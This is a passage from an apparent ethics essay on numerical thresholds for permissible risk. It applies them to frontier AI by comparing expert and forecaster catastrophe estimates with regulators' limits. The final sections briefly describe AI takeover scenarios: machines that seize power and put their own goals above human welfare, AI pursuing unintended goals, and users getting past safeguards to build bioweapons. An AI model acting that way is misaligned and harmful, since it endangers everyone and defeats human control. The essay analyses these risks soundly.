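Setting *a* to 1 and counting only people alive today avoids paralysis in this example, but it permits too much risk in total. If each of 8 billion people imposed the full permitted risk of 1 in 800 billion, humanity would have about a 1 percent chance of extinction every year. To prevent this, the threshold would have to apply to everyone's combined conduct, and each person's share might again be too small to permit ordinary activities.

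A de minimis rule could let people ignore the chance that crossing a street ends the world, but it offers less and less protection against paralysis because *d* has to fall along with *t*. If *d* stayed fixed, *t* would eventually drop below it, and agents could then ignore risks that they were forbidden to impose. With *d* at one in a million a year, *t* reaches *d* at 10,000 deaths if *a* = 1 and at about 700 deaths if *a* = 2.

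Kent thinks it is premature to object that his limits would make life "unliveable". He wants to limit the risks from specific mechanisms, such as a particular collider experiment, and he thinks further research could have considerably lowered the upper bound on that risk. If consistent limits proved impossible to apply, he would reconsider them.

There is a good reason to restrict the rule to specific mechanisms, although doing so can look like an arbitrary exemption for using the streets. A pedestrian who delays a car might cause a fatal meeting or prevent one, and she has no evidence about which is more likely. The same 8 billion people are at stake either way, so on her evidence she doesn't raise anyone's overall risk. The staff of a laboratory that creates a dangerous virus have good reason to think that they do raise it. This answers the objection for most everyday acts, but not for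 Smith's shopper, who knows that driving past the diplomatic buildings makes a disaster slightly more likely. If the threshold fell steeply enough as the possible harm grew, she would have to take the other route, even if it were much longer.

### When everyone would die together

Both sides can accept at least one limit on extinction risk. TU Delft calculates a person's individual risk from an accident by multiplying two probabilities:

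individual risk = P(accident) × P(the person dies, given the accident)

If an accident would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability of the accident, so HSE's individual limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, applies directly to that probability. An industrial project with a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of killing everyone would exceed this limit, even though HSE's societal criterion with *a* = 0 would permit it. The Dutch individual limit for houses near new industrial sites is stricter, at one in a million a year, and it would also apply, because an accident that killed everyone would reach every house.

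Someone who thinks that different people's claims can't be added together has no reason to reject a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 on each person's risk of death, because the limit applies to each person separately. Anyone may demand that nobody expose them to a higher risk, and they keep that claim even though everyone else has it too. Someone who thinks the threshold should fall as the possible harm grows will find this limit far too high, but will agree that nothing above it should be allowed. Both could still make exceptions, for instance if a project was the only way to prevent a more likely disaster.

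The individual limit is much less useful for disasters that leave most people alive. Suppose an event would kill a million people chosen at random from the whole world. Each person's chance of being among them is 1 in 8,000, so an individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would permit an 80 percent chance of the event every year. The case for a separate limit on societal risk is therefore clearest for catastrophes well short of extinction.

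A project that risked human extinction would not be acceptable just because the risk was slightly below the individual limit. A chance slightly below 1 in 10,000 a year of killing 8 billion people amounts to nearly 800,000 expected deaths a year. HSE's duty to keep reducing the risk would still apply, and the number of lives at stake would justify very expensive precautions.

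## Whether any threshold can avoid being arbitrary

If anyone may demand protection from risks above HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, it is fair to ask why the limit isn't 1 in 9,000 or 1 in 20,000. The same question arises for any other numerical threshold. People who call a threshold arbitrary may mean that it is vague, that nothing explains its exact position, or that crossing it makes too large a moral difference. One of these objections can apply to a threshold without the others.

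### What is wrong with an arbitrary line

Suppose A gives B a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and C gives D a 1 in 100,001 risk. The risks differ by about one in 10 billion, which is a tenth of the risk from a toaster with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a neighbour. Yet if the threshold *t* lies between the two risks, A infringes a right and C doesn't.

If the threshold is vague, nobody can say whether it falls between two risks of similar probability. This is a much more serious fault in a law than in a moral principle, because a factory owner needs to know the legal limit before she builds and a court has to apply it afterwards. A moral principle can still be clear about some cases without an exact threshold, just as a five-year-old is clearly a child even though there is no exact day on which a child becomes an adult. Similarly, ordinary Russian roulette can be clearly above the threshold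 and making toast clearly below it. But a vague principle gives no answer for risks in the unclear region, which may be where people most want one.

An arbitrary threshold is mainly a problem for morality. A legislature can choose 1 in 100,000 because it needs some limit and this one is reasonable. Nobody chose the moral threshold, so if it is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 200,000, something about people or harms must explain why. Hansson argues that theories of rights can't explain this because they have no method of their own for setting a probability limit, so the limit would have to come from outside the theory. He follows Nozick, who remarked that a tradition that counts stealing a pin as a rights violation has never set a minimum size for harms that are certain to occur.

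The third complaint, about disproportion, is also much more damaging to a moral principle than to a law. Everyone understands that a driver at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 30, and that the law has to set a limit somewhere. A moral threshold can't be justified in that way. If a company imposed the larger of the two risks on all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 80,000, compared with 79,999.2 for the smaller risk. It is hard to believe that the company would infringe 8 billion rights in the first case and none in the second.

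Making the threshold vague reduces the disproportion, because no tiny step then leads from a clearly permitted risk to a clearly forbidden one. But it doesn't explain why the unclear region is where it is. Moral theorists may not need an exact number, since, as Adler notes, a vague moral standard could still justify a law with a bright line. A threshold view does need a reason for putting the line roughly where it does, and several have been popular.

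### A fraction of the risk people already face

One way to set a threshold is to permit some fraction of a risk that people already face. The NRC's goal for prompt deaths, for example, is 0.1 percent of the risk from other accidents. But the background risk doesn't determine what the fraction should be. The safety factor of 100 for poisons has a similar problem. Adler quotes Rodricks and his co-authors, who call it "merely an accepted stopping point" and note that 200, 500 or 1,000 would give more assurance.

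It is also unclear why natural background risk should make it permissible to impose more risk. Suppose falling trees kill 1 in 100,000 people in B's village each year. If A installs a machine that adds an equal risk, A doubles the danger to B and is responsible for half of it. B can reasonably say that the trees don't excuse A, just as Kent said that asteroids don't excuse a dangerous experiment. Limiting each added risk to a small fraction of the background risk doesn't solve the problem either, because a thousand companies that each added 0.1 percent would together double the danger.

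A more promising idea is that an added risk doesn't matter if it can't be distinguished from normal background variation. The Health Physics Society took a position like this in 1996, when it advised against numerical risk estimates for low doses of radiation, partly because nobody could detect any extra harm. But undetectable risks can still harm people. In Hansson's example, a chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10 to 10.5 percent, which means five more people get cancer, even though nobody can distinguish the increase from chance.

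Hansson says that, as a rough rule, population studies reliably detect only relative increases in risk of about 10 percent or more. The lifetime risk of death from a common disease such as lung cancer or heart disease is around 10 percent, so even a sensitive study could miss an extra risk of 1 in 100. A threshold at the limit of detection would therefore let a company kill one in every hundred people it exposed. The most commonly proposed limits are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, which are a thousand and ten thousand times lower. Hansson adds that these figures reflect what people accept, which may differ from what is acceptable.

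### Letting the law choose

Speed limits and the age of majority suggest that people can have good reason to respect a threshold even when only an authority's decision explains its exact position. No fact about maturity makes 18 a better age than 18 and a week, and no fact about cars makes 30 miles an hour a better limit than 29. But people need a common rule, and once an authority has chosen one, they can rely on it. A pedestrian, for example, decides when to cross partly on the assumption that drivers keep to the limit.

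This answers the complaint that the threshold's exact position is arbitrary, as long as the authority chose from a reasonable range, but it doesn't explain what makes a range reasonable. A law that permitted any risk up to 1 in 6 would not make it permissible to play Russian roulette on a sleeping person, so something other than law must limit what the law may permit.

Convention also gives no direct guidance where nobody has made a rule. Suppose the reasonable range for a threshold runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and A invents a machine that gives B a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which no law covers. A can't claim the freedom to go up to 1 in 10,000, and B can't insist on 1 in a million, because a legislature might reasonably have chosen either limit or one in between. The range itself seems only to forbid A from imposing risks above it. Within the range, he has to justify the machine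 to B by its benefits and his precautions, and he has good reason to ask for a public rule before he builds more of them. The threshold is then a vague moral line that laws may make precise.

### The cost of safety and the loss of liberty

Comparing costs with benefits, as HSE does between its two limits, can produce much more exact numbers. Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* uses an illustrative value of $5 million for each life that reversing cameras save. At that value, a $50 camera is worth fitting if it lowers the chance of a death by more than 1 in 100,000. The line falls there because $50 divided by $5 million is 1 in 100,000. This method also removes the disproportion, because the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,001 is worth about a twentieth of a cent, so someone just on the wrong side of the line has made a trivial mistake.

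But this number applies to one precaution at one price. It doesn't settle how much risk B must tolerate once A has taken every precaution worth its cost. If dumping A's chemical in the pond gives B a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, the expected loss is $5,000, so the same reasoning allows A to dump it there whenever safe disposal costs more than that, even though A gets the saving and B bears the risk. Keating objects that such a calculation treats different people's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. Hansson objects to adding up harms on similar grounds.

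An argument from liberty avoids this by basing the threshold on what people would lose if a risk were illegal. They would lose nearly everything if all risks were illegal, which explains why the line can't be at zero. The argument also implies that the line should fall as safer alternatives appear, which seems right. If driverless cars became cheap and killed a tenth as many people, it would be harder to defend driving by hand.

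A threshold permits every act below a certain level of risk, but the loss of liberty is a reason to permit only valuable activities, such as making toast and driving. A ban on low-risk roulette would take away no freedom worth having, however many revolvers A used. The liberty argument therefore gives no reason to permit the game, even if it is as unlikely to kill as driving is.

### Comparing complaints person by person

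Some philosophers therefore compare the risk with what people gain from the activity, without treating any probability as basic. T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* holds that an act is right if and only if it is permitted by a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Each person may object only for reasons of her own, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a large one. In an example from Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), contractualists would save Ann from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache.

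It is less obvious how strong someone's complaint is when she will probably escape harm. Under Johann Frick's *ex ante contractualism* (2015), its strength is that of the complaint she would have if the harm were certain, multiplied by the probability of the harm before the act. He supports this with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of being unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of death.

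About 1,000 children will die if everyone gets Vaccine 2. An *ex post* contractualist, who looks at complaints in the eventual outcome, chooses Vaccine 1, because dying is worse than losing the use of a leg. Frick instead asks what would be best for one child considered alone. Rüger sets full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 2 is then worth 9.99 to each child and Vaccine 1 is worth 8. Frick concludes that Vaccine 2 is justifiable to every child, including those who die, because it was in each child's interest when the choice was made.

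For driving, the view compares a bystander's discounted complaint with what a driver would lose if she had to stay at home. Contractualists don't have to measure complaints in money, but doing so makes the comparison easier to follow. If a death counts as a loss of $13 million, as in the example about McCarthy's payment rules, each person along the route of a 10-mile trip has a complaint worth a hundredth of a cent. The driver can easily have a stronger complaint against a ban.

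The drunk driver, whose trip is a hundred times as dangerous, gives each person a complaint worth only one cent, which is less than she would lose by paying for a taxi. To condemn her, a contractualist has to consider a principle that would let everyone drive like that. NHTSA's count for 2024 includes about 25,800 deaths in crashes that involved a driver outside the victim's vehicle. In a country of about 340 million people, this is an annual risk of roughly 1 in 13,000, which gives each person a complaint worth about $1,000. Most people would lose more than that if there were no road transport. If all driving were a hundred times as dangerous, the annual risk would be 1 in 130 and the complaint would be worth nearly $100,000, so people could reasonably reject the principle.

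In effect, comparing complaints still sets a threshold. If someone would lose $10,000 a year without road transport, her complaint against a ban is stronger than the complaint of a person put at risk until that risk reaches 1 in 1,300 a year. The comparison explains why the threshold falls there, and practices just above and just below it are almost equally easy to justify. But the threshold changes with the size of the benefit. It also depends on whether the principle covers one trip or all driving, so the problem of how to group acts remains.

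Rüger thinks that Frick's discounting also reintroduces adding up complaints, which contractualists reject. In one example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. Zeta's box is weak, and the other 25 are made of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at Zeta's box, which would kill her, or at the other 25, which would disfigure the hostages inside with flying glass and lower each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he kills everyone. Contractualists should save Zeta, because her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's.

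If the boxes are instead opaque, nobody knows who is in the weak one, and each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there. Shooting at the weak box gives each hostage an expected well-being of about 9.62, compared with about 9.52 for shooting at the others. On Frick's view you should therefore let the villain kill the person in the weak box. Rüger doesn't see why it should matter whether the boxes are opaque, and he seems right. The same number of people suffer the same harms either way, and the person who dies loses her full complaint only because nobody knows she is in the weak box.

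*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of the risk given someone's evidence. If the position of the hostages counts as an objective fact, whoever is in the weak box would regain their full complaint. But the bullet's position in a spun revolver is then also an objective fact, and a sleeper facing an empty chamber may have no complaint.

Another objection to ex ante contractualism, made in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that it fails to show that anyone owes compensation to the victims of everyday risky practices. Before a trip, a pedestrian's complaint about the risk is worth a hundredth of a cent, and the driver's interest outweighs it. If that settled what they owed each other, the driver would owe her no compensation for breaking her leg.

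### A fair system of risk-taking

Like McCarthy, Hansson starts from a right against all risk, but he has a different account of what overrides it. He develops this account by correcting a series of simpler rules. Permitting a risk whenever the total benefit outweighs it would let some people endanger others for their own profit. If the benefit to the person at risk had to outweigh the risk, all traffic would stop, because that person gains nothing from strangers driving around Stockholm.

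People can solve this problem by exchanging permissions to impose risks. Each person lets the others drive, and everyone is better off. The exchange can also involve different risks. One factory endangers you to make a product you never use, while a distant factory endangers other people to make something you do use. On this view, a risk is permissible if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

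That rule would still allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds that the system must be equitable, so that each person gets a fair share of its advantages. He presents this as a preliminary proposal that needs to be specified further.

The appeal to a fair system of shared risks handles several hard cases well. Ordinary driving is permissible because nearly everyone it endangers also depends on it. The only toaster owner in town may make toast, even though his neighbours get none, because they impose small risks of their own. Playing Russian roulette on someone is wrong at any odds because no fair system needs it. Drunk driving is wrong because people can have all the advantages of road transport without it.

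The system also has an effective threshold, because it can't work to someone's advantage if the total risk to her exceeds what she gains. But this limit may be very high, since modern society benefits most people so much that a factory could add a 1 in 1,000 risk to B's life and still leave him far better off than he would be outside that society. To object, B has to compare the system with a similar one that has no factory or a cleaner one. That seems the right comparison, but it requires judging which alternatives are available and what they would cost, and a probability alone can't settle either question.

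### Giving priority to avoiding harm

Keating thinks avoiding serious harm should come before providing benefits. By harm he means an impaired condition, such as blindness, a lost limb or chronic pain, that takes away powers people need whatever their aims are. Most benefits matter only to people with particular aims. This is why it is normally wrong to break a competitor's finger but not to drive him out of business, even if he would prefer the broken finger.

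He is happy to balance costs and benefits when money can repair the damage. In a 1910 American case, a ship stayed tied to somebody else's dock during a storm, and the court permitted this but made the shipowner pay for the damage. Death and disability are different because no later payment repairs them, so the terms have to be fair before anyone takes the risk. He describes two stricter standards for such harms:

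- **Safety.** People must reduce the risk until no significant risk of devastating injury remains, even if the last precautions cost more than they are worth in money.
- **Feasibility.** People must reduce a significant risk as far as they can without endangering the long-term survival of the activity. This suits activities that a society can't do without but can't make safe.

The word "significant" reintroduces a threshold. Keating needs one to avoid paralysis and defends it by the argument from liberty, but he gives no number. His example of an unsafe product is a brand of latex gloves. According to evidence at trial, between 5 and 17 percent of American health workers had developed an allergy to latex. That would be significant under any plausible threshold, so the case doesn't help to show where the threshold lies.

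Driving shows why he needs a threshold. He argues that only something of comparable importance can justify a serious harm. The pleasure of a Sunday drive is not comparable to a death, however many drivers enjoy it. If the drive is permissible, it must be because the risk is too small to count as significant or because the freedom to travel is important enough. If the risk from driving as a whole is significant, the feasibility standard seems to fit best, and it would require more than most countries do, such as speed limiters and alcohol locks in every car. These would make driving slower and more expensive, but people would still drive.

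### When the agent cannot know the number

Even a well-founded threshold is of little use to someone who can't tell whether her risk is above or below it. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that conscientious people are usually in this position. She imagines a man who wants to know how likely an hour's walk with his Pit Bull, Faustus, is to cause an accident. From national figures, the owner calculates a probability of 0.00000137, or about 1 in 730,000. But Faustus belongs to a breed with a dangerous reputation and lives in a crowded city, which suggests a higher risk. He is also good-natured, nearly always on a lead, and has an experienced owner, which suggests a lower one.

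The owner could look for studies of each factor, but that would take a lot of time and some training in statistics, and the studies may not exist. He could guess, multiplying by ten for the breed and by two for the crowds, then dividing by five, two and two for the other three factors. These adjustments cancel out and leave him at 1 in 730,000. If the breed actually multiplies the risk by a thousand, the answer is about 1 in 7,300. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would permit the walk at the first risk but not at the second. Or he could keep the national average, although he has no reason to think it applies to Faustus.

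Burri thinks an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would often refuse to assign a probability. This problem is separate from choosing which average to use, since the reasoner may know exactly which factors matter and still have no data on them. If permissibility depends on the probability, it is indeterminate whether the owner may walk his dog, which is hard to believe about such an ordinary activity.

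The objection is less damaging to thresholds than to theories that need a precise figure for expected harm, because a threshold only requires the agent to know which side of it her risk falls on. Burri accepts that this is sometimes possible. An experienced owner who walks a friendly Labrador on a lead in the countryside can treat the national average as an upper limit, since everything about her case makes it safer. Precision also matters less when the margin is wide. Burri criticises James Lenman for stipulating that a country drive carries a one in a million risk of death and that setting off explosions in a kitchen carries a risk of one in ten, but these figures differ by a factor of 100,000, so even a thousandfold error would not reverse the comparison. Her objection is strongest when a case is near the threshold or, as with Faustus, the possible error is very large.

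She proposes instead that people generally follow their society's rules of due care, such as laws about dog leads, and depart from them when the purpose of the rule clearly requires or permits it. A retired police dog handler may skip a compulsory training course if it would teach her nothing. A beginner shouldn't adopt an aggressive dog that he is too weak to hold, even if he always uses a lead. Similarly, drivers can slow below the speed limit in fog without calculating anybody's chance of death.

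This leaves the number to the people who write the rules. Burri says such rules are defensible only if the risk to society is sufficiently low when people generally follow them, and no other workable rules would keep it similarly low with less loss of liberty. "Sufficiently low" is another threshold, but it applies to a whole population, where officials can count accidents. She proposes this strategy for activities that already have defensible rules. A's machine is new, with no rules to follow and no accidents to count, so the strategy can't help him decide what to do with it.

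## Where frontier AI development falls

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and the companies that build them are in much the same position as A with his new machine. They have few settled rules of due care and no past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. The main difference is that they may be exposing everyone alive to it. Experts and forecasters have estimated the risk anyway, and most of their estimates are above the limits that regulators set for other industries.

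### Estimates of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of a three-round survey in late 2025 of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI, including cyberattacks, disinformation and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their answers between rounds after seeing the group's. The experts came from industry, academia, government and the community, according to UQ News' *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026).

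In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. They thought cost-effective safeguards would help, but still put every risk above 5 percent with those safeguards in place.

These probabilities are for catastrophic outcomes, not extinction specifically. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage (even if nobody died) or the collapse of democratic norms.

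Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 to 12 percent. He also reports estimates of 2 to 25 percent from AI researchers and company heads. According to Häggström, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave an estimate of 10 to 25 percent in 2023. Häggström's own estimate is well into double digits.

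People in the field often call such a figure *P(doom)*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as a subjective probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires anyone who states such a probability to define the event, the setting in which people use the AI, the period and the evidence. It also separates two routes to an existential outcome:

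P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Here E is the existential outcome and C is a particular large catastrophe. The second term covers cases in which people gradually and permanently lose control of their institutions without such a catastrophe. Two people may both estimate the risk at 10 percent when one has in mind mostly extinction and the other mostly a loss of control that kills nobody. A limit on the risk of death applies only to the outcomes that kill people.

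### Which limits the estimates exceed

To compare an estimate with a yearly limit, one has to spread it over the period it covers. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe within *n* years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

A 2 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 averages about 2.7 in 10,000 a year over the 74 years from 2026, or 1 in 3,700. If the catastrophe killed everyone, this would be each person's yearly risk of dying in it, almost three times HSE's upper limit for the public. The forecasters' higher figure, 12 percent, averages about 1 in 580 a year, or 17 times the limit.

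The table works backwards from some of the limits to the highest chance of killing everyone by 2100 that each would permit.

| Limit | Yearly risk | Highest permitted chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, societal limit with *a* = 0 | 1 in 5,000 | 1.5 percent |
| HSE, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.74 percent |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 13,500 |
| HSE, societal limit extended with *a* = 1 | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 11 billion |
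| Kent's limit for killing everyone | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 14 trillion |

Even the forecasters' lowest estimate fails all five. An estimate of 0.5 percent would pass the first two but would still amount to 40 million expected deaths.

The comparison depends on both assumptions. If the whole 2 percent falls within the next ten years, the yearly risk during that decade is about 1 in 500. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity instead of everyone, each person's yearly risk drops to 1 in 37,000, which is within HSE's upper limit. That catastrophe would still exceed the most lenient societal limit, because it would kill 800 million people and its probability would still be 1 in 3,700 a year.

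The expert panel's figures show the same difference between individual and societal risk. A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2.1 percent a year. If the catastrophe killed a million people chosen at random worldwide, each person's yearly risk would be only about 1 in 380,000. But 2.1 percent is about a hundred times HSE's societal limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. MIT likewise concludes that most established frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

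### Doubts about the numbers

There are good reasons to distrust all these estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can specify in advance how a system might fail. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI that people use in open-ended settings, and there is no consensus on how best to model its risks. Koessler and colleagues note that there is also little data from past incidents, so estimates depend mostly on models and expert judgment.

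Some developers cite this uncertainty as a reason to leave a risk out of their safety frameworks. The AI company Cohere, for example, excludes self-replicating AI because it considers studies of that risk's likelihood "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

The numbers could also be far too high. Many people on the expert panel work on AI risk, and someone who thinks a danger is slight is less likely to make a career of it. The published figures are averages, which a few extreme answers can raise: if nine experts say 1 percent and one says 91 percent, the average is 10 percent. The figures also look less plausible when combined. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

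1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

The risks overlap, since competition between companies might lead one of them to release a dangerous system, so the true total should be lower. Still, anyone who thinks a catastrophe by 2030 is unlikely has reason to doubt some of the separate estimates.

Another weakness of extinction estimates is that extinction requires several things to go wrong. In outline, Häggström argues that people can build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize power, that this could happen fairly soon, and that such machines may put their own goals above human welfare unless somebody ensures that they don't. A sceptic who gives each step a 10 percent chance, assuming the ones before it, arrives at 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent, which is below the 0.74 percent that HSE's upper limit would permit.

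But doubting an estimate is not enough to bring the risk below the limit. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is no risk, but admits that the forecasters who say 12 percent might be right. For her overall estimate to fall below 0.74 percent, she has to be about 94 percent sure they are wrong. To get below HSE's broadly acceptable level, she has to be more than 99.9 percent sure. Some people may have arguments good enough to justify that much confidence, but the absence of reliable methods does not justify it.

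### One company's share

These figures are for the whole industry. If three companies contributed equally to a 2 percent risk by 2100, each would impose an annual risk of about 1 in 11,000 and stay within HSE's upper limit, although their combined risk would be almost three times that limit. The same problem arose when the van company divided its work among a thousand self-employed drivers.

HSE applies its limit to one large plant at a time, which works reasonably well because most people live near only a few plants. Everyone on Earth is exposed to every frontier AI company, so testing each person's total risk means adding the companies' risks together rather than testing each company separately.

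A company might reply that it adds almost nothing to the risk, because its competitors would build the same systems if it stopped. A commenter on the forum post *On extinction risk over time and AI* makes this point about laboratories that believe the risk is at least 10 percent. If the others will carry on, one laboratory can do little alone to prevent the outcome, though it could try to coordinate a pause. But if four companies all reason this way, each concludes that its own contribution is close to zero, even though the total risk is still 2 percent.

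Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The reply might justify a company that really made its competitors safer, but it doesn't show that the people at risk have no complaint. Someone who plays Russian roulette with another person's life isn't excused because someone else was waiting to pull the trigger.

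### Aaronson's 2 percent

In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term *Faust parameter* for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in return for continuing to develop AI. He put his own at 2 percent. According to Häggström, Aaronson thinks that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity, and that the hope of AI saving people from them is worth that risk.

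The risk that humanity would face without AI matters too. If humanity faced a 5 percent chance of extinction without AI, and AI cut that to 1 percent while adding 2 percent of its own, the total would fall to about 3 percent. Developing AI would then make everyone safer, and a limit on the risk that AI adds would forbid it even though each person has reason to want it. This argument holds only if AI reduces other risks by more than it adds, which its developers would have to show.

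Häggström's reply starts with a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge as it opens to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, and the driver at least asks them. Häggström doubts that AI companies need every person's consent, because that would give everyone a veto over any large project, but he thinks they need some form of democratic approval. He also puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system.

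It seems right to place the burden on the companies, since they choose to impose the risk and know the most about their systems. A threshold is still needed, because a developer has to know how small the risk must be. Häggström won't name a number for his own Faust parameter, saying only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk. If he is right about the current risk, this is enough for his conclusion, just as one can condemn Russian roulette without knowing the exact threshold.

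He also warns against applying the 2 percent to each release. If a company may run a 2 percent risk for one model, it could presumably do the same for the next, and so could its competitors. After *n* such releases, the probability that humanity has survived is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 50 percent at the 35th release.

*On extinction risk over time and AI* extends this argument. If people accept a risk of extinction whenever someone offers a good enough reason, they will almost certainly go extinct eventually, so they should refuse now. The post makes exceptions where AI lowers the overall risk or prevents something worse than extinction.

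This does not always follow, because risks that keep shrinking need not add up to certainty. If the first release carries a 2 percent risk and each later one half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds about 4 percent. The commenter on the post makes a related point, that success could bring lasting safety and so end the series of gambles. The argument is therefore strongest against companies that keep taking similar risks with no prospect of reducing them. It also supports reading Aaronson's 2 percent as a limit on the whole project, which is how he stated it.

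### Lives saved and incomes gained

The benefits of AI could also be very large. A 2026 paper by Nick Bostrom deals with the timing of advanced AI and the lives it might save. As a rough illustration, about 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of 8 billion. A very optimistic assumption is that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. In that case, if only the number of lives matters, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile.

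Under more realistic assumptions, a year's delay doesn't have to reduce extinction risk as much to be justified. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the delay has to lower the risk by only 0.075 percentage points. Counting years of life lost reduces this figure further, because many of those who die each year are old and would lose fewer years than the average victim of extinction. Including future generations, which the calculation leaves out, would also reduce it.

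It also treats killing people as no worse than failing to save them. Huemer suggests, as an illustration, that causing one death is as bad as failing to prevent 50. At that ratio, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by just 0.015 percentage points, even if AI would prevent every death. Someone who believes in a constraint against killing can therefore accept all the optimistic forecasts about medicine and still favor waiting.

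The economist Charles Jones has studied the trade-off between economic growth and existential risk. An illustrative calculation shows why it is hard to settle. Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer, and a year of life at today's income is worth six times a year's income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, she should accept a risk of death *p* up to the point where

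(1 − p)(6 + ln 10) = 6

which gives about 28 percent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, ln 10 becomes 0.9 and the answer falls to about 13 percent. An assumption about how much people enjoy extra money, which nobody can test at ten times today's incomes, has cut the acceptable risk by more than half.

Both answers are also far higher than most people would expect. The calculation is about a person choosing a gamble for herself, so it doesn't show that a company may make the same gamble on her behalf. It also assumes that she receives her share of the growth, so it gives someone who would gain nothing from AI no reason to accept any risk.

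### What Australians said they would accept

A survey of 933 Australians gives some evidence of what risks people would accept from AI. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025. Noetel reports that 94 percent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

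Four in five respondents supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority supported a delay of 50 years. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the ten-year delay prevents 360 million expected deaths. But about 600 million people will die during those ten years without advanced AI. On the most optimistic forecast, AI would prevent these deaths, so the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevents. The respondents probably don't expect AI to prevent most deaths, or they care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about gaining a benefit.

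These answers are limited evidence about a threshold. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as flying may be thinking of medical software or driverless cars, not extinction. If half of the respondents would reject a 1 percent risk, the rest would accept it or are unsure, so the survey doesn't support a limit that everyone would agree to.

Noetel also claims that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation, or 30,000 times on the estimates of AI experts. He doesn't show the calculation, but his other figures suggest how it works:

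1. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000.
2. He compares the AI risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day. With about 330 people on each, this also comes to about 600,000 deaths a year.
3. So the ratio seems to compare *expected* yearly deaths from AI with actual deaths from flying.
4. Over 74 years, 600,000 deaths a year makes 44 million, or 0.56 percent of 8 billion.
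5. If this comes from the forecasters' 2 percent, the average catastrophe would kill about 28 percent of humanity. The same reasoning applied to 30,000 times and 12 percent gives about 35 percent.

The figure is therefore a reasonable summary of the forecasts, if one accepts them, but it depends as much on the safety of flying as on the risk from AI. The ratio is so large because aviation kills only about 1 in 53 million of the world's people each year. An expected 600,000 deaths a year from AI gives the average person a 1 in 13,300 annual chance of dying, which is slightly below HSE's upper limit for the public.

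The choice of comparison also matters. A flight carries a 1 in 30 million risk of death, so a person who takes 50 flights a year runs an annual risk of 1 in 600,000. The AI risk is about 45 times as great as hers. Someone who demands aviation's level of safety could mean the risk per flight, the frequent flyer's annual risk, or the rule that limits the probability of each catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour.

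### Tests that need no probability

Normic risk and the knowledge rule may be useful for AI because neither requires an estimate that people can't reliably make. Applying them to AI is an inference, since the standard examples involve revolvers, toasters and soldiers.

On Smith's account, the question is how much special explanation a catastrophe would need. If an AI with safeguards that normally work helped a terrorist make a biological weapon, people would want to know how he got past the safeguards and obtained the materials. But when hundreds of millions of people use a system, it is normal for some of them to be malicious and look for ways around its safeguards, so the catastrophe would be closer to a foreseeable result than to a freak event.

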